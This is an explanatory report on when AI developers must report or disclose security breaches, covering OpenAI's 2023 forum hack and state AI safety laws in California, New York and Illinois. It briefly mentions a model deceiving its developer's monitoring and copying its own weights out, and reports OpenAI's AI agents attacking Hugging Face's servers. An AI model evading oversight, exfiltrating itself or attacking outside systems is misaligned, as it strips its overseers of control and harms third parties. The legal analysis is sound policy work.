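# Disclosure and Reporting Duties When an AI Developer Discovers a Security Breach

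## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and who might be told

A security breach occurs when someone gets into a company's computer systems or data without permission. Many countries require companies to report breaches. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules out of concern that criminals would misuse people's personal details, or that shareholders would trade without knowing about a serious loss. The rules suit AI developers poorly, because an AI developer's most valuable possession may be a file of numbers that contains no names or bank details, and the people its theft could hurt may be neither customers nor shareholders.

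A developer that discovers an intruder has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and how much to disclose. These decisions depend on what the intruder took and on how much the company knows, which is often very little in the first days.

As far as outsiders can tell, no company has yet had to make this decision over the theft of a complete model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, lists no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025, though it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a company may have lost a model without noticing or without disclosing it.

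### What an intruder can take

**Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Their theft matters to the developer, which may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and to its country, which may lose a technological lead. It also matters to the wider public, because many of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests are in the weights themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove these safeguards and distribute the altered model. Such a thief would also be free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies towards caution.

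Stealing weights usually means exfiltration, which is copying data out of a system without permission. The original stays in place, so the only sign of the theft may be an entry in a network traffic log.

**Source code and training methods** are the know-how behind the model. Their loss matters mostly to the developer and its government, because a rival can use them to catch up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with weights, which a thief can use at once, with no further research. A stolen method is useful only when someone with enough computing power, data and engineers applies it, but that person can then use it for one generation of models after another. A thief without those resources can sell the method to someone who has them.

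Methods are also much harder to guard. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the workshop behind the RAND study thought that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call, though this is the informed opinion of a group of twenty experts and not a measurement. Even written material takes up little room. When the authorities arrested Dongfan Chung, an engineer who had worked on the space shuttle and the B-1 bomber, he had 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in his house. The US Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), in *Foreign Spies Stealing US Economic Secrets in Cyberspace*, calculated that the text would fit on one CD. A transfer of that size is far easier to miss than the copying of a large model. If a secret leaks in conversation, a legal duty triggered by an intrusion into a computer system may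 never arise.

The theft of **internal messages** can affect the developer, its staff, and anyone who dealt with the company in confidence. Researchers explain methods to each other in chat channels, often more clearly than in the code, and the same channels may contain the terms of an unfinished deal or complaints about weak security.

**Customer data** includes account details, payment records and, at an AI company, whatever people typed or uploaded. Its theft may expose customers to fraud or embarrassment and reveal business customers' secrets.

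**Access credentials** are the passwords and digital keys that let a person or program into a system. Stolen credentials can give an intruder access to everything else the developer stores, so their theft matters to everyone whose information is kept there. An intruder with "root" access, the highest level, has the same power as the system's administrator. US Department of Justice guidance for victims of cyber incidents (2018) says this includes opening files, changing permissions, and adding or removing accounts. After an intrusion at that level, a company still has to work out what the intruder could have reached, even if it saw no data leave its systems.

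A single chat channel can contain several of these categories, such as a training recipe, a password and a customer's name, and a different law may apply to each.

### Who might be told

The security team normally learns of a breach first, followed by senior managers and the board. Other staff may also need to know early, if only to change their passwords and stop using a compromised channel, but any employee who knows about the breach might talk about it.

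Of the outsiders a company might tell, the police and intelligence agencies can help the most. They may be able to recover stolen data using legal powers that a company lacks, and the Department of Justice urges victims who learn where their data went to report it immediately. They can also try to identify the thief. In 2011 the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive observed that few private companies could identify an intruder, and that they cared more about limiting the damage than about who had attacked them.

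Companies often fear that talking to the police means handing over evidence against themselves. The Department of Justice says investigators usually need technical data about the intruder's movements, which a company can separate from any assessment of its own security failings. It offers to accept a summary or an excerpt instead of a full forensic report. This is some reassurance, although the department has an interest in getting the information.

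Regulators differ from others who might be told because some of them can punish the company for the weaknesses that let the intruder in. Information given to one public authority also does not reliably reach the others. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021, the company told the FBI. Five days after the attack, the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no technical information about it, according to *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* (Ellis, 2021), a policy paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

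Customers who learn of a breach can change passwords, watch their accounts or stop sending sensitive files. Investors can reconsider what the company is worth. Ellis cites a study which found that only 37 per cent of breaches at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, appeared in filings with the securities regulator between 2011 and 2017. Leaving the rest out of filings was not necessarily illegal, since some of those breaches may have been too small to matter to investors. The figure also predates the current US rule.

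The general public includes people whom a stolen model could harm but who have no contract with the company. An ordinary person can do less after learning that someone has copied a model, but lawmakers, journalists and outside researchers could use the information.

A breached company might also tell rival developers, because whoever broke into one AI laboratory has good reason to try others. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on protecting models from tampering, proposes an official centre through which AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would exchange incident reports and early warnings. Most critical-infrastructure sectors in the United States, such as energy and finance, already have a similar body. Companies once worried that sharing such information with competitors would breach antitrust law, and a 2015 federal statute created an exception for technical details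 of threats and defences. That statute has an expiry date, so the protection lasts only if Congress renews it.

### Reports and disclosures

A company reports a breach when it notifies a public authority, usually in confidence, and discloses a breach when it tells the public or investors. A company can report a breach without disclosing it, so people who complain that a company "covered up" an intrusion may mean either that it did not report the breach or that it did not disclose it.

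California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which explain how they manage serious risks. Reports of serious safety incidents instead go to a state agency and are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice for the most capable models similarly has developers report serious incidents, but expects them to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only in limited circumstances.

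Confidentiality makes reporting easier for companies. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive described companies' fear that an announcement would damage their standing with investors, bankers, suppliers and customers, which explains much of their silence. A confidential report avoids most of that damage, provided it stays confidential. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported promptly or whether the authority acted on the report.

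Companies protect source code mainly as a trade secret, a status that lasts only while the information is not generally known, is valuable for that reason, and is kept secret through reasonable precautions. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that disclosing code could therefore destroy its protection. This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a public notice, but a much weaker reason for silence, because a company can announce that someone copied its code without publishing any of it. A more realistic worry is that a frank account of poor security would help an opponent argue that the precautions were never reasonable.

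### When the clock starts

Rules that require a report or disclosure usually set a deadline that starts running when the company reaches a certain state of knowledge, called the trigger. Two laws can allow the same number of days and still produce very different due dates because their triggers differ.

Suppose that on a Monday night a monitoring system raises an alarm because a server that stores model weights has sent an unusually large amount of data out of the company's network. An engineer may simply have been making a backup.

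By Thursday the security team has gone through the logs. The transfer ran under the account of an employee who was asleep at the time, and the data went to a machine the company does not own. Nobody has seen the stolen file, but the company now has a reasonable belief that someone took the weights.

Two weeks later an extortionist sends part of the weights as proof, and engineers confirm the theft by matching that part to the original.

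A deadline might run from any of these points. Some rules count from discovery, which leaves room for argument about what the company discovered on Monday. Alaska's breach law is clearer. It covers both the unauthorised acquisition of personal information and a "reasonable belief" that it has happened, according to Justia's survey of US state laws, *Security Breach Notification Laws*. If the stolen file had been a customer list, what the company knew on Thursday would have been enough in Alaska. Under EU data-protection law, a company may investigate briefly before regulators treat it as aware of a breach, but it must begin promptly and cannot wait until it is certain.

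Under investor law, the duty to disclose depends instead on whether the event is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would consider it. A company can be sure a theft took place and still be unsure whether it was material.

Rules also differ in how serious an event must be before it has to be reported. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023), a law firm's summary of a US government review, lists thresholds ranging from "serious impact" through "substantial loss" to "disruption". In some cases the possibility of harm is enough, so even a security alarm might have to be reported.

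Any reporting duty triggered by knowledge of a breach is weak because a company that does not look will not know, and one that keeps poor logs may never get past the alarm stage. A company may fail to find out without meaning to. The Department of Justice tells victims to turn on logging immediately if it was off, but by then there may be no record of how the intruder got in. An administrator may also leave an intruder connected for a while to learn how far the break-in extends, which improves the company's knowledge but gives the thief more time. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive found that many victims of economic espionage learn of the theft only years later, if at all.

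### Laws written for other losses

Even after confirming a theft of its own secrets, a company has often had no duty to tell anyone. In 2011 the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive said that the law did not require companies to disclose that they had lost sensitive information or that an outsider had broken into their computers. This was close to the truth for a stolen design or formula, with securities law the main exception, but it was too broad for personal information. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Security Breach Notification Laws* counted 46 states that by then had notification laws covering personal information.

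Ten years later, Ellis similarly complained that although all 50 states had laws on personal data, some of the most dangerous attacks involved none. He cited the Colonial Pipeline attack, which disrupted nearly half of the East Coast's fuel supplies. These laws mostly don't cover stolen model weights either, though lawyers could argue that they apply because models can memorise scraps of personal data from their training material. Securities law can apply to stolen secrets, but only if the loss is material, and it generally excludes companies that aren't publicly traded.

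The gap exists despite the many rules on reporting. A US government review counted 52 federal incident-reporting requirements in force or proposed, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), another law-firm summary. Each applies to a particular kind of data, industry or contract, and a developer can fall outside many of them. AI safety law is the newest addition and the only family of rules in the table below that is based on the danger of the model itself.

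| Kind of rule | Whom or what it protects | Who usually receives the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety law | People whom a highly capable model could harm | A state agency or the EU's AI regulators |
| Investor law | Shareholders and people thinking of buying shares | The market |
| Personal-data law | People whose details the company holds | Those people, and often a regulator |
| Government-contract rules | Government information and systems | The government customer |
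| Critical-infrastructure rules | Services on which the public depends | A sector regulator or national cyber agency |

Bills before the US Congress would add federal duties to this list, and other provisions let a government ask for delay or silence. The EU's AI safety duties for providers of the most capable models took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so neither applied when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found in 2023 that an intruder had been inside its systems.

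## OpenAI's 2023 breach and the decision to tell no one outside the company

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The public found out on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times reported the breach, citing two people familiar with it. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran the same article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

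OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, and they made no public statement. The article appeared fourteen to fifteen months after that meeting, and possibly as many as eighteen months after the break-in.

The account rests on anonymous sources, and the newspaper was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time, as the article acknowledged. But OpenAI has confirmed the core of it. In a statement to the technology site TechRepublic, quoted in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), the company said it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees. It did not dispute the report that it had not informed the FBI.

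OpenAI did not report or disclose the breach to anyone outside the company. It did tell its entire staff, which made the breach hard to keep secret.

### The reasons for silence

What we know of the executives' reasoning comes from the same two people. OpenAI does not appear to have set it out publicly.

OpenAI's executives decided against an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. If that was right, customers had no passwords to change and no fraud to watch for, so there was little point in writing to them. That reason is weaker for not telling the public, because the people with the most at stake in OpenAI's designs were not its customers. It also depends on how thoroughly the company checked. People write freely in an internal forum, so to rule out the theft of customer information, someone would have had to go through every post the intruder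 could open, including those with no sign of copying. It isn't publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI did this.

The executives also believed that the incident did not threaten national security, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Jackson presents this as the reason OpenAI didn't go to the police, but the original article reports the belief and the decision together without quite saying that one led to the other.

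A company can try to identify an intruder from the network addresses and tools they used, the times of their logins, and the account that let them in. Sometimes the intruder gets in touch to boast or ask for money, which can settle the matter quickly. OpenAI may have had good evidence of this kind, but it has never published any, so it is hard to be very confident that its belief about the hacker was right. Intruders can rent or hijack network addresses, and a competent intelligence service would willingly pass for an amateur. OpenAI's belief was also one reason it did not call the agencies best placed to check that belief by comparing this break-in with others.

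Even if the hacker was a private individual, as the executives believed, that settled less than they seem to have thought. A private individual can sell what he has stolen or post it online. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer whom Jackson consulted, said that both state-backed groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI companies, although he cited no cases. Hacking by a private person is also a crime that the FBI investigates, and Colonial Pipeline told the FBI when criminals attacked it.

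The article reports that the hacker did not reach the systems that house the models. It does not list this among the executives' reasons for telling no one outside the company, but it must have influenced them. It matters because the hacker could not run any of OpenAI's models without the weights. How sure the company could be that the hacker had not reached those systems depends on how good its logs were and on whether anyone had ever pasted a password or access key into the forum.

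### What a thief could do with design details

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which details the hacker took. The forum covered the company's latest technologies, and the break-in came at about the time OpenAI released GPT-4, in March 2023. OpenAI declined to publish that model's size, architecture or training method, citing competition and safety. It was therefore treating this kind of information as sensitive in the same spring that it decided not to report the theft of some of it to the authorities.

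Posts about what had failed might be the most valuable to a rival able to use the designs, since they would save it from repeating expensive experiments. A lone hacker could sell the material and also use it to plan a second break-in. An internal forum shows who works on what and which systems they use, which would help the hacker write a convincing fake message to the right engineer.

The executives had some reason to be calm. The article cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others which found that the AI systems of the time were not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the newspaper that the theft of her own company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society, though it might help a bad actor "down the road". OpenAI's executives could reasonably have thought the same in 2023. But the studies and Amodei's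 answer are about what criminals could do with a finished model. They have little bearing on the worry some OpenAI employees raised after the April meeting, that China or another adversary could steal the technology and gain from it over several years.

Taken at face value, OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing the breach are a fair argument against a public announcement but a weak one against a confidential report. The Department of Justice accepts a summary of the technical evidence, so calling the FBI would have taken some staff time and carried a small risk of a leak. The FBI might well have done nothing, but it might also have recognised the intruder.

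### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. According to the New York Times article, he sent the board a memo after the breach, arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024.

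He gave his own account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he wrote the memo in 2023 because he thought OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" against the theft of model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He first showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he shared it with a couple of board members. By his account, the board pressed the leadership about security, the leadership was unhappy with him, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He said someone in that department told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

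OpenAI's stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a sensitive reference. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a different version from the news site The Information, in which the alleged leak was to journalists. Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because he had already been warned over the memo.

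OpenAI denies the connection. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said it also disagreed with his descriptions of its security, "notably this incident", which it had dealt with and told its board about before he joined.

That last remark is hard to reconcile with either the newspaper's account or Aschenbrenner's. If the board already knew about the forum breach before he arrived, the breach can't be the event that happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo. A footnote to Patel's transcript adds to the doubt. According to the footnote, an earlier link pointed to an incident other than the one Aschenbrenner meant, but it doesn't identify the right one. Either someone has the dates wrong, or OpenAI had another serious security incident in 2023 that it has never described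 in public. The evidence doesn't settle which, but the second possibility would matter more for judging how much AI companies keep to themselves.

Neither side has published the memo, the warning or the dismissal letter, so the dispute over motive rests on Aschenbrenner's word against OpenAI's. Both could be partly right, since OpenAI may have had a genuine complaint about the document he shared and still treated it more harshly because he had already annoyed the leadership. Aschenbrenner was unusually free to talk because, by his account, he had turned down equity worth close to a million dollars rather than sign a non-disclosure agreement. When Patel asked whether a colleague who had signed could have given the same interview, he said quite possibly not.

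### What the law required in 2023

On the public facts, OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the theft to anyone. Hacking victims in the United States are not generally required to go to the police. The EU and California's AI safety duties came too late to apply, and even those mainly cover models and their weights. When the story came out in July 2024, American safeguards for the most advanced models were still only preliminary plans, according to a Reuters summary in Insurance Journal, *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*.

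Securities law gave no stronger basis for requiring disclosure. OpenAI was a private company, and the current federal rule on disclosing cyber incidents, which dates from July 2023, applies to listed ones. Antifraud law covers private companies when they sell shares, but it forbids misleading statements and does not require notice of every loss. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, is listed. It would have had to disclose the breach only if the theft of some design discussions at another company was material to its own shareholders, which is hard to imagine for a business of that size.

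State breach laws generally protect items such as a Social Security or bank account number linked to a person's name, and posts about model design do not contain such information. EU data-protection law is much broader and can cover a name in a chat message, but it would be hard to apply to the staff forum of a San Francisco company unless the posts included details about people in Europe. Government-contract rules would have mattered only if the forum held government information, and nothing public suggests that it did. Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but its duties had not taken effect by 2023 because officials had not yet written the detailed rules it required.

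Whether several of these laws required OpenAI to report the breach depends on what was in the stolen posts, which only OpenAI knows. A private contract could also have required it to notify a partner. Still, the executives' first reason for silence, that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, addresses the question a lawyer would have asked in 2023. They may have asked whom they were obliged to tell and found no one.

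### What has come out since

OpenAI has said almost nothing more about the 2023 breach since July 2024, and no US official appears to have commented on it publicly. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of the company, opened in September 2026, concerns a different event, the attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on the company Hugging Face (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*).

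According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a reprint from November 2026, five people told Reuters that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about lax security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. A Romanian account of the same reporting, Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, adds that some research documentation was also available on the messaging platform Slack. If the same was true in 2023, an intruder in the messaging systems could have learned a great deal without access to a model. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in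 separate systems with restricted access and that the shared code store does not contain model weights, but this describes its systems in 2026, which may have been different in 2023.

OpenAI's internal messages were still exposed in the summer of 2026. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported that researchers at the security company Hacktron had found a flaw that could have given them full access to OpenAI's Slack. The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI, whose security chief first called their effort "pretty sad", then apologised. The company paid them $6,500.

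In October 2026 OpenAI publicly disclosed a different kind of intrusion, a hidden recording device found in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi citizen, and prosecutors charged him with planting it. The charge is unproven. A court filing describes regular contact between him and a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. It would be wrong to read too much into the contrast with 2023, because this case involved a suspected foreign connection from the start, and an arrest is difficult to keep quiet.

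OpenAI's position on the law has changed more clearly. In September 2026 it called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements for advanced AI, including incident reporting rules (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*). Some American states had already passed such rules.

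## Reporting to California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws closely based on it. All three laws require AI developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the state within days. But none requires a developer to report that someone has stolen a copy of its most capable model, unless the theft has already led to someone's death or injury.

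### Whom California's law covers, and what they must report

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can pass the threshold by fine-tuning an older model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

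Frontier developers of any size must report incidents, but the state can fine only those above that revenue threshold for failing to do so. A young laboratory that has trained a huge model on investors' money but earned little must therefore report, but can't be fined if it doesn't. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, described the law as targeting only companies above the threshold, which is true of the duty to publish a safety framework but not of the duty to report incidents. A cloud company that only stores someone else's weights is not a frontier developer, even if someone stole them from its servers.

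The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them, and this is an event "that results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
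- A model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

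None of the four kinds covers the theft of source code, training methods or internal messages. SB 53 would therefore not require OpenAI to report a repeat of the 2023 hack of its staff forum.

When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates the response to disasters. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more later, but doesn't have to. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending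 on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

### A theft that hurts nobody

In the earlier example, a company noticed a suspicious transfer on a Monday night and had proof two weeks later that someone had taken its weights. On those facts, it never has to report to California, because nobody has died or been hurt.

The clause on catastrophic risk doesn't cover the theft itself, even if the weights were worth more than a billion dollars. The law counts intangible property, but the loss has to arise from something the model did, and the model plays no active part when someone copies its weights. A fall in the company's own value doesn't count either, because the law excludes lost equity.

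Even if no one was injured, the clause on deception would probably require a developer to report that a model had tricked the developer's monitoring system and copied its own weights to an outside machine. Oddly, the developer would not have to report a spy copying the same file from the same server under the same circumstances.

The 24-hour rule doesn't fill the gap, even when stolen weights put people in immediate danger, because it applies only to a critical safety incident, and a theft of weights isn't one until someone has been hurt. For weights, the faster deadline therefore applies only after a first injury, when more are likely to follow. The rule matters more when a model has deceived its developer.

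The punctuation suggests that the words about death or injury limit all three items in the list, because access, modification and exfiltration share a single object, "the model weights", and the limiting words come after it. If those words limited only exfiltration, access would be reportable without death or injury, but theft would still be reportable only if it resulted in one of them. A lawyer could then argue that every theft involves access, but a company's own counsel is unlikely to volunteer that reading.

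A theft that isn't reportable at first can become reportable later. Suppose the thief sells the model, and a year later a buyer uses it to make a poison that injures someone. The 15 days would run from when the developer discovered the incident, so it would first have to learn of the injury and connect it to the stolen copy. The developer receives no data from a copy running on someone else's machines. Police might find the connection if they seized the buyer's computer, or the buyer might boast about it, but in many cases nobody would discover it.

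California does restrict what a company can say after such a theft. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company whose weights were stolen can lawfully stay silent, but it takes a legal risk if it assures the public that they are secure. Large developers must also publish a framework covering how they protect unreleased weights, and the state can fine them for breaking it. So a large developer that promised in its framework to tell the authorities about any theft would have to report it.

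It is hard to tell from the text whether lawmakers intended the clause to be so narrow. The same act's chapter on whistleblowers defines the weights incident more broadly, to include damage to or loss of property.

State officials have already applied the law's threshold to a real event, though not a theft of weights. In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing the following month that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the local news site Mission Local. If an attack by hundreds of agents on another company fell below the threshold, officials are unlikely to interpret the law broadly enough to cover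 a quiet copying of files.

### New York's two definitions

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The wording of the weights clause had already spread before the report was published, and in New York it replaced stronger wording.

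New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The signed text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to report "safety incidents", even if nobody had been hurt. These included theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention.

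Under that wording, the developer of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would have struggled to deny that the model's theft raised the risk, because a thief can remove the safeguards. But the developer of a weaker model could have argued that its theft did not.

When another person, such as a thief, inflicted the harm, the December text attributed it to the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor, the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. A company could therefore have claimed that a theft fell outside the definition because its security was good enough. But one that reported a theft came close to conceding that its security had been poor, which a reporting rule should not require.

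Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had proposed wording largely taken from California. According to the political magazine City & State (2025), her proposal gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only when one had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders got her to accept a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report on reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

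The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the December article and narrowed its definition of an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of that amendment, counts unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This matches California's definition, as do the other three kinds of incident. The December version was due to take effect 90 days after signing, about a week before Hochul signed the amendment, so its broader duty may have been law for a few days. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

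New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they either determine that one has occurred or learn enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. That belief has to cover the whole incident, including the injury, so a company that reasonably believes someone has stolen its weights, but has no reason to think anyone is hurt, has nothing to report.

The trigger would matter if police told a developer that a poisoning suspect appeared to have used a stolen copy of its model. In New York, the 72 hours would start as soon as the evidence supported a reasonable belief. In California, the company could argue that it had discovered nothing until the link was certain. New York has also kept California's separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger, with the same limitation.

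Reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large frontier developers will each pay a share of the office's costs, and each must file a statement naming its owners and three people the office can contact. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, compared with $10 million and $30 million in the December text.

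The office can also write rules, and the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. In principle, it could use that power to require reports of thefts that have hurt nobody. A developer would probably object that the legislature had just considered and removed a definition covering such thefts, and a court might agree.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Capitol News Illinois, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had so far been unwilling.

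The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires incident reports and uses California's four definitions, including the injury condition. A frontier developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York and, as there, apply only to large developers.

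It is not entirely clear when incident reporting begins in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the core requirements in a sentence that opens with 1 January 2028. In the act itself, that date applies to the safety frameworks and audits, and the section on incidents has no date. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the act takes effect and incident reporting begins on 1 January 2027. The act's wording fits the 2027 date better, and a developer would be unwise to count on the later one.

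Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings. The audit doesn't directly cover incident reports, but a framework has to explain how the company protects its weights and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor can see unredacted material. So an auditor might come across a theft that no law required the company to report, although the company could redact the details before publication.

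| Law | When theft of weights counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | It results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE, as signed in December 2025 | It shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours from learning of it or from reasonable belief | Attorney General and homeland security division | Replaced in March 2026 |
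| New York RAISE, as amended | It results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | It results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | January 2027, on the likelier reading |

### What happens to a report

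California's Office of Emergency Services already has a portal where developers can submit incident reports confidentially, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also use it to report suspected incidents. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and New York and Illinois have copied the exemption, so journalists and competitors cannot use public-records requests to get the reports in any of the three states. The California legislature explained in the act that the reports could contain information that might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason for secrecy in the first weeks after an incident, but it weakens over the years, and the exemption has no end date.

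Redaction, which is easy to confuse with this exemption, applies to documents that companies must publish, such as safety frameworks. A developer may black out passages to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the original for five years. Incident reports go to the state in confidence, so there is no public copy to redact.

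California officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they have no duty to share it with anyone, even the FBI. Before sharing it, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office has similar discretion, but it must consider sending a report to the state's Attorney General. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives reports from the start.

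The public will get annual summaries at most. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and combined. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. Anonymising will be difficult because only a few companies train models of this size. If there were only one incident in a year, almost any detail could identify the company, so officials may publish little more than the number of incidents.

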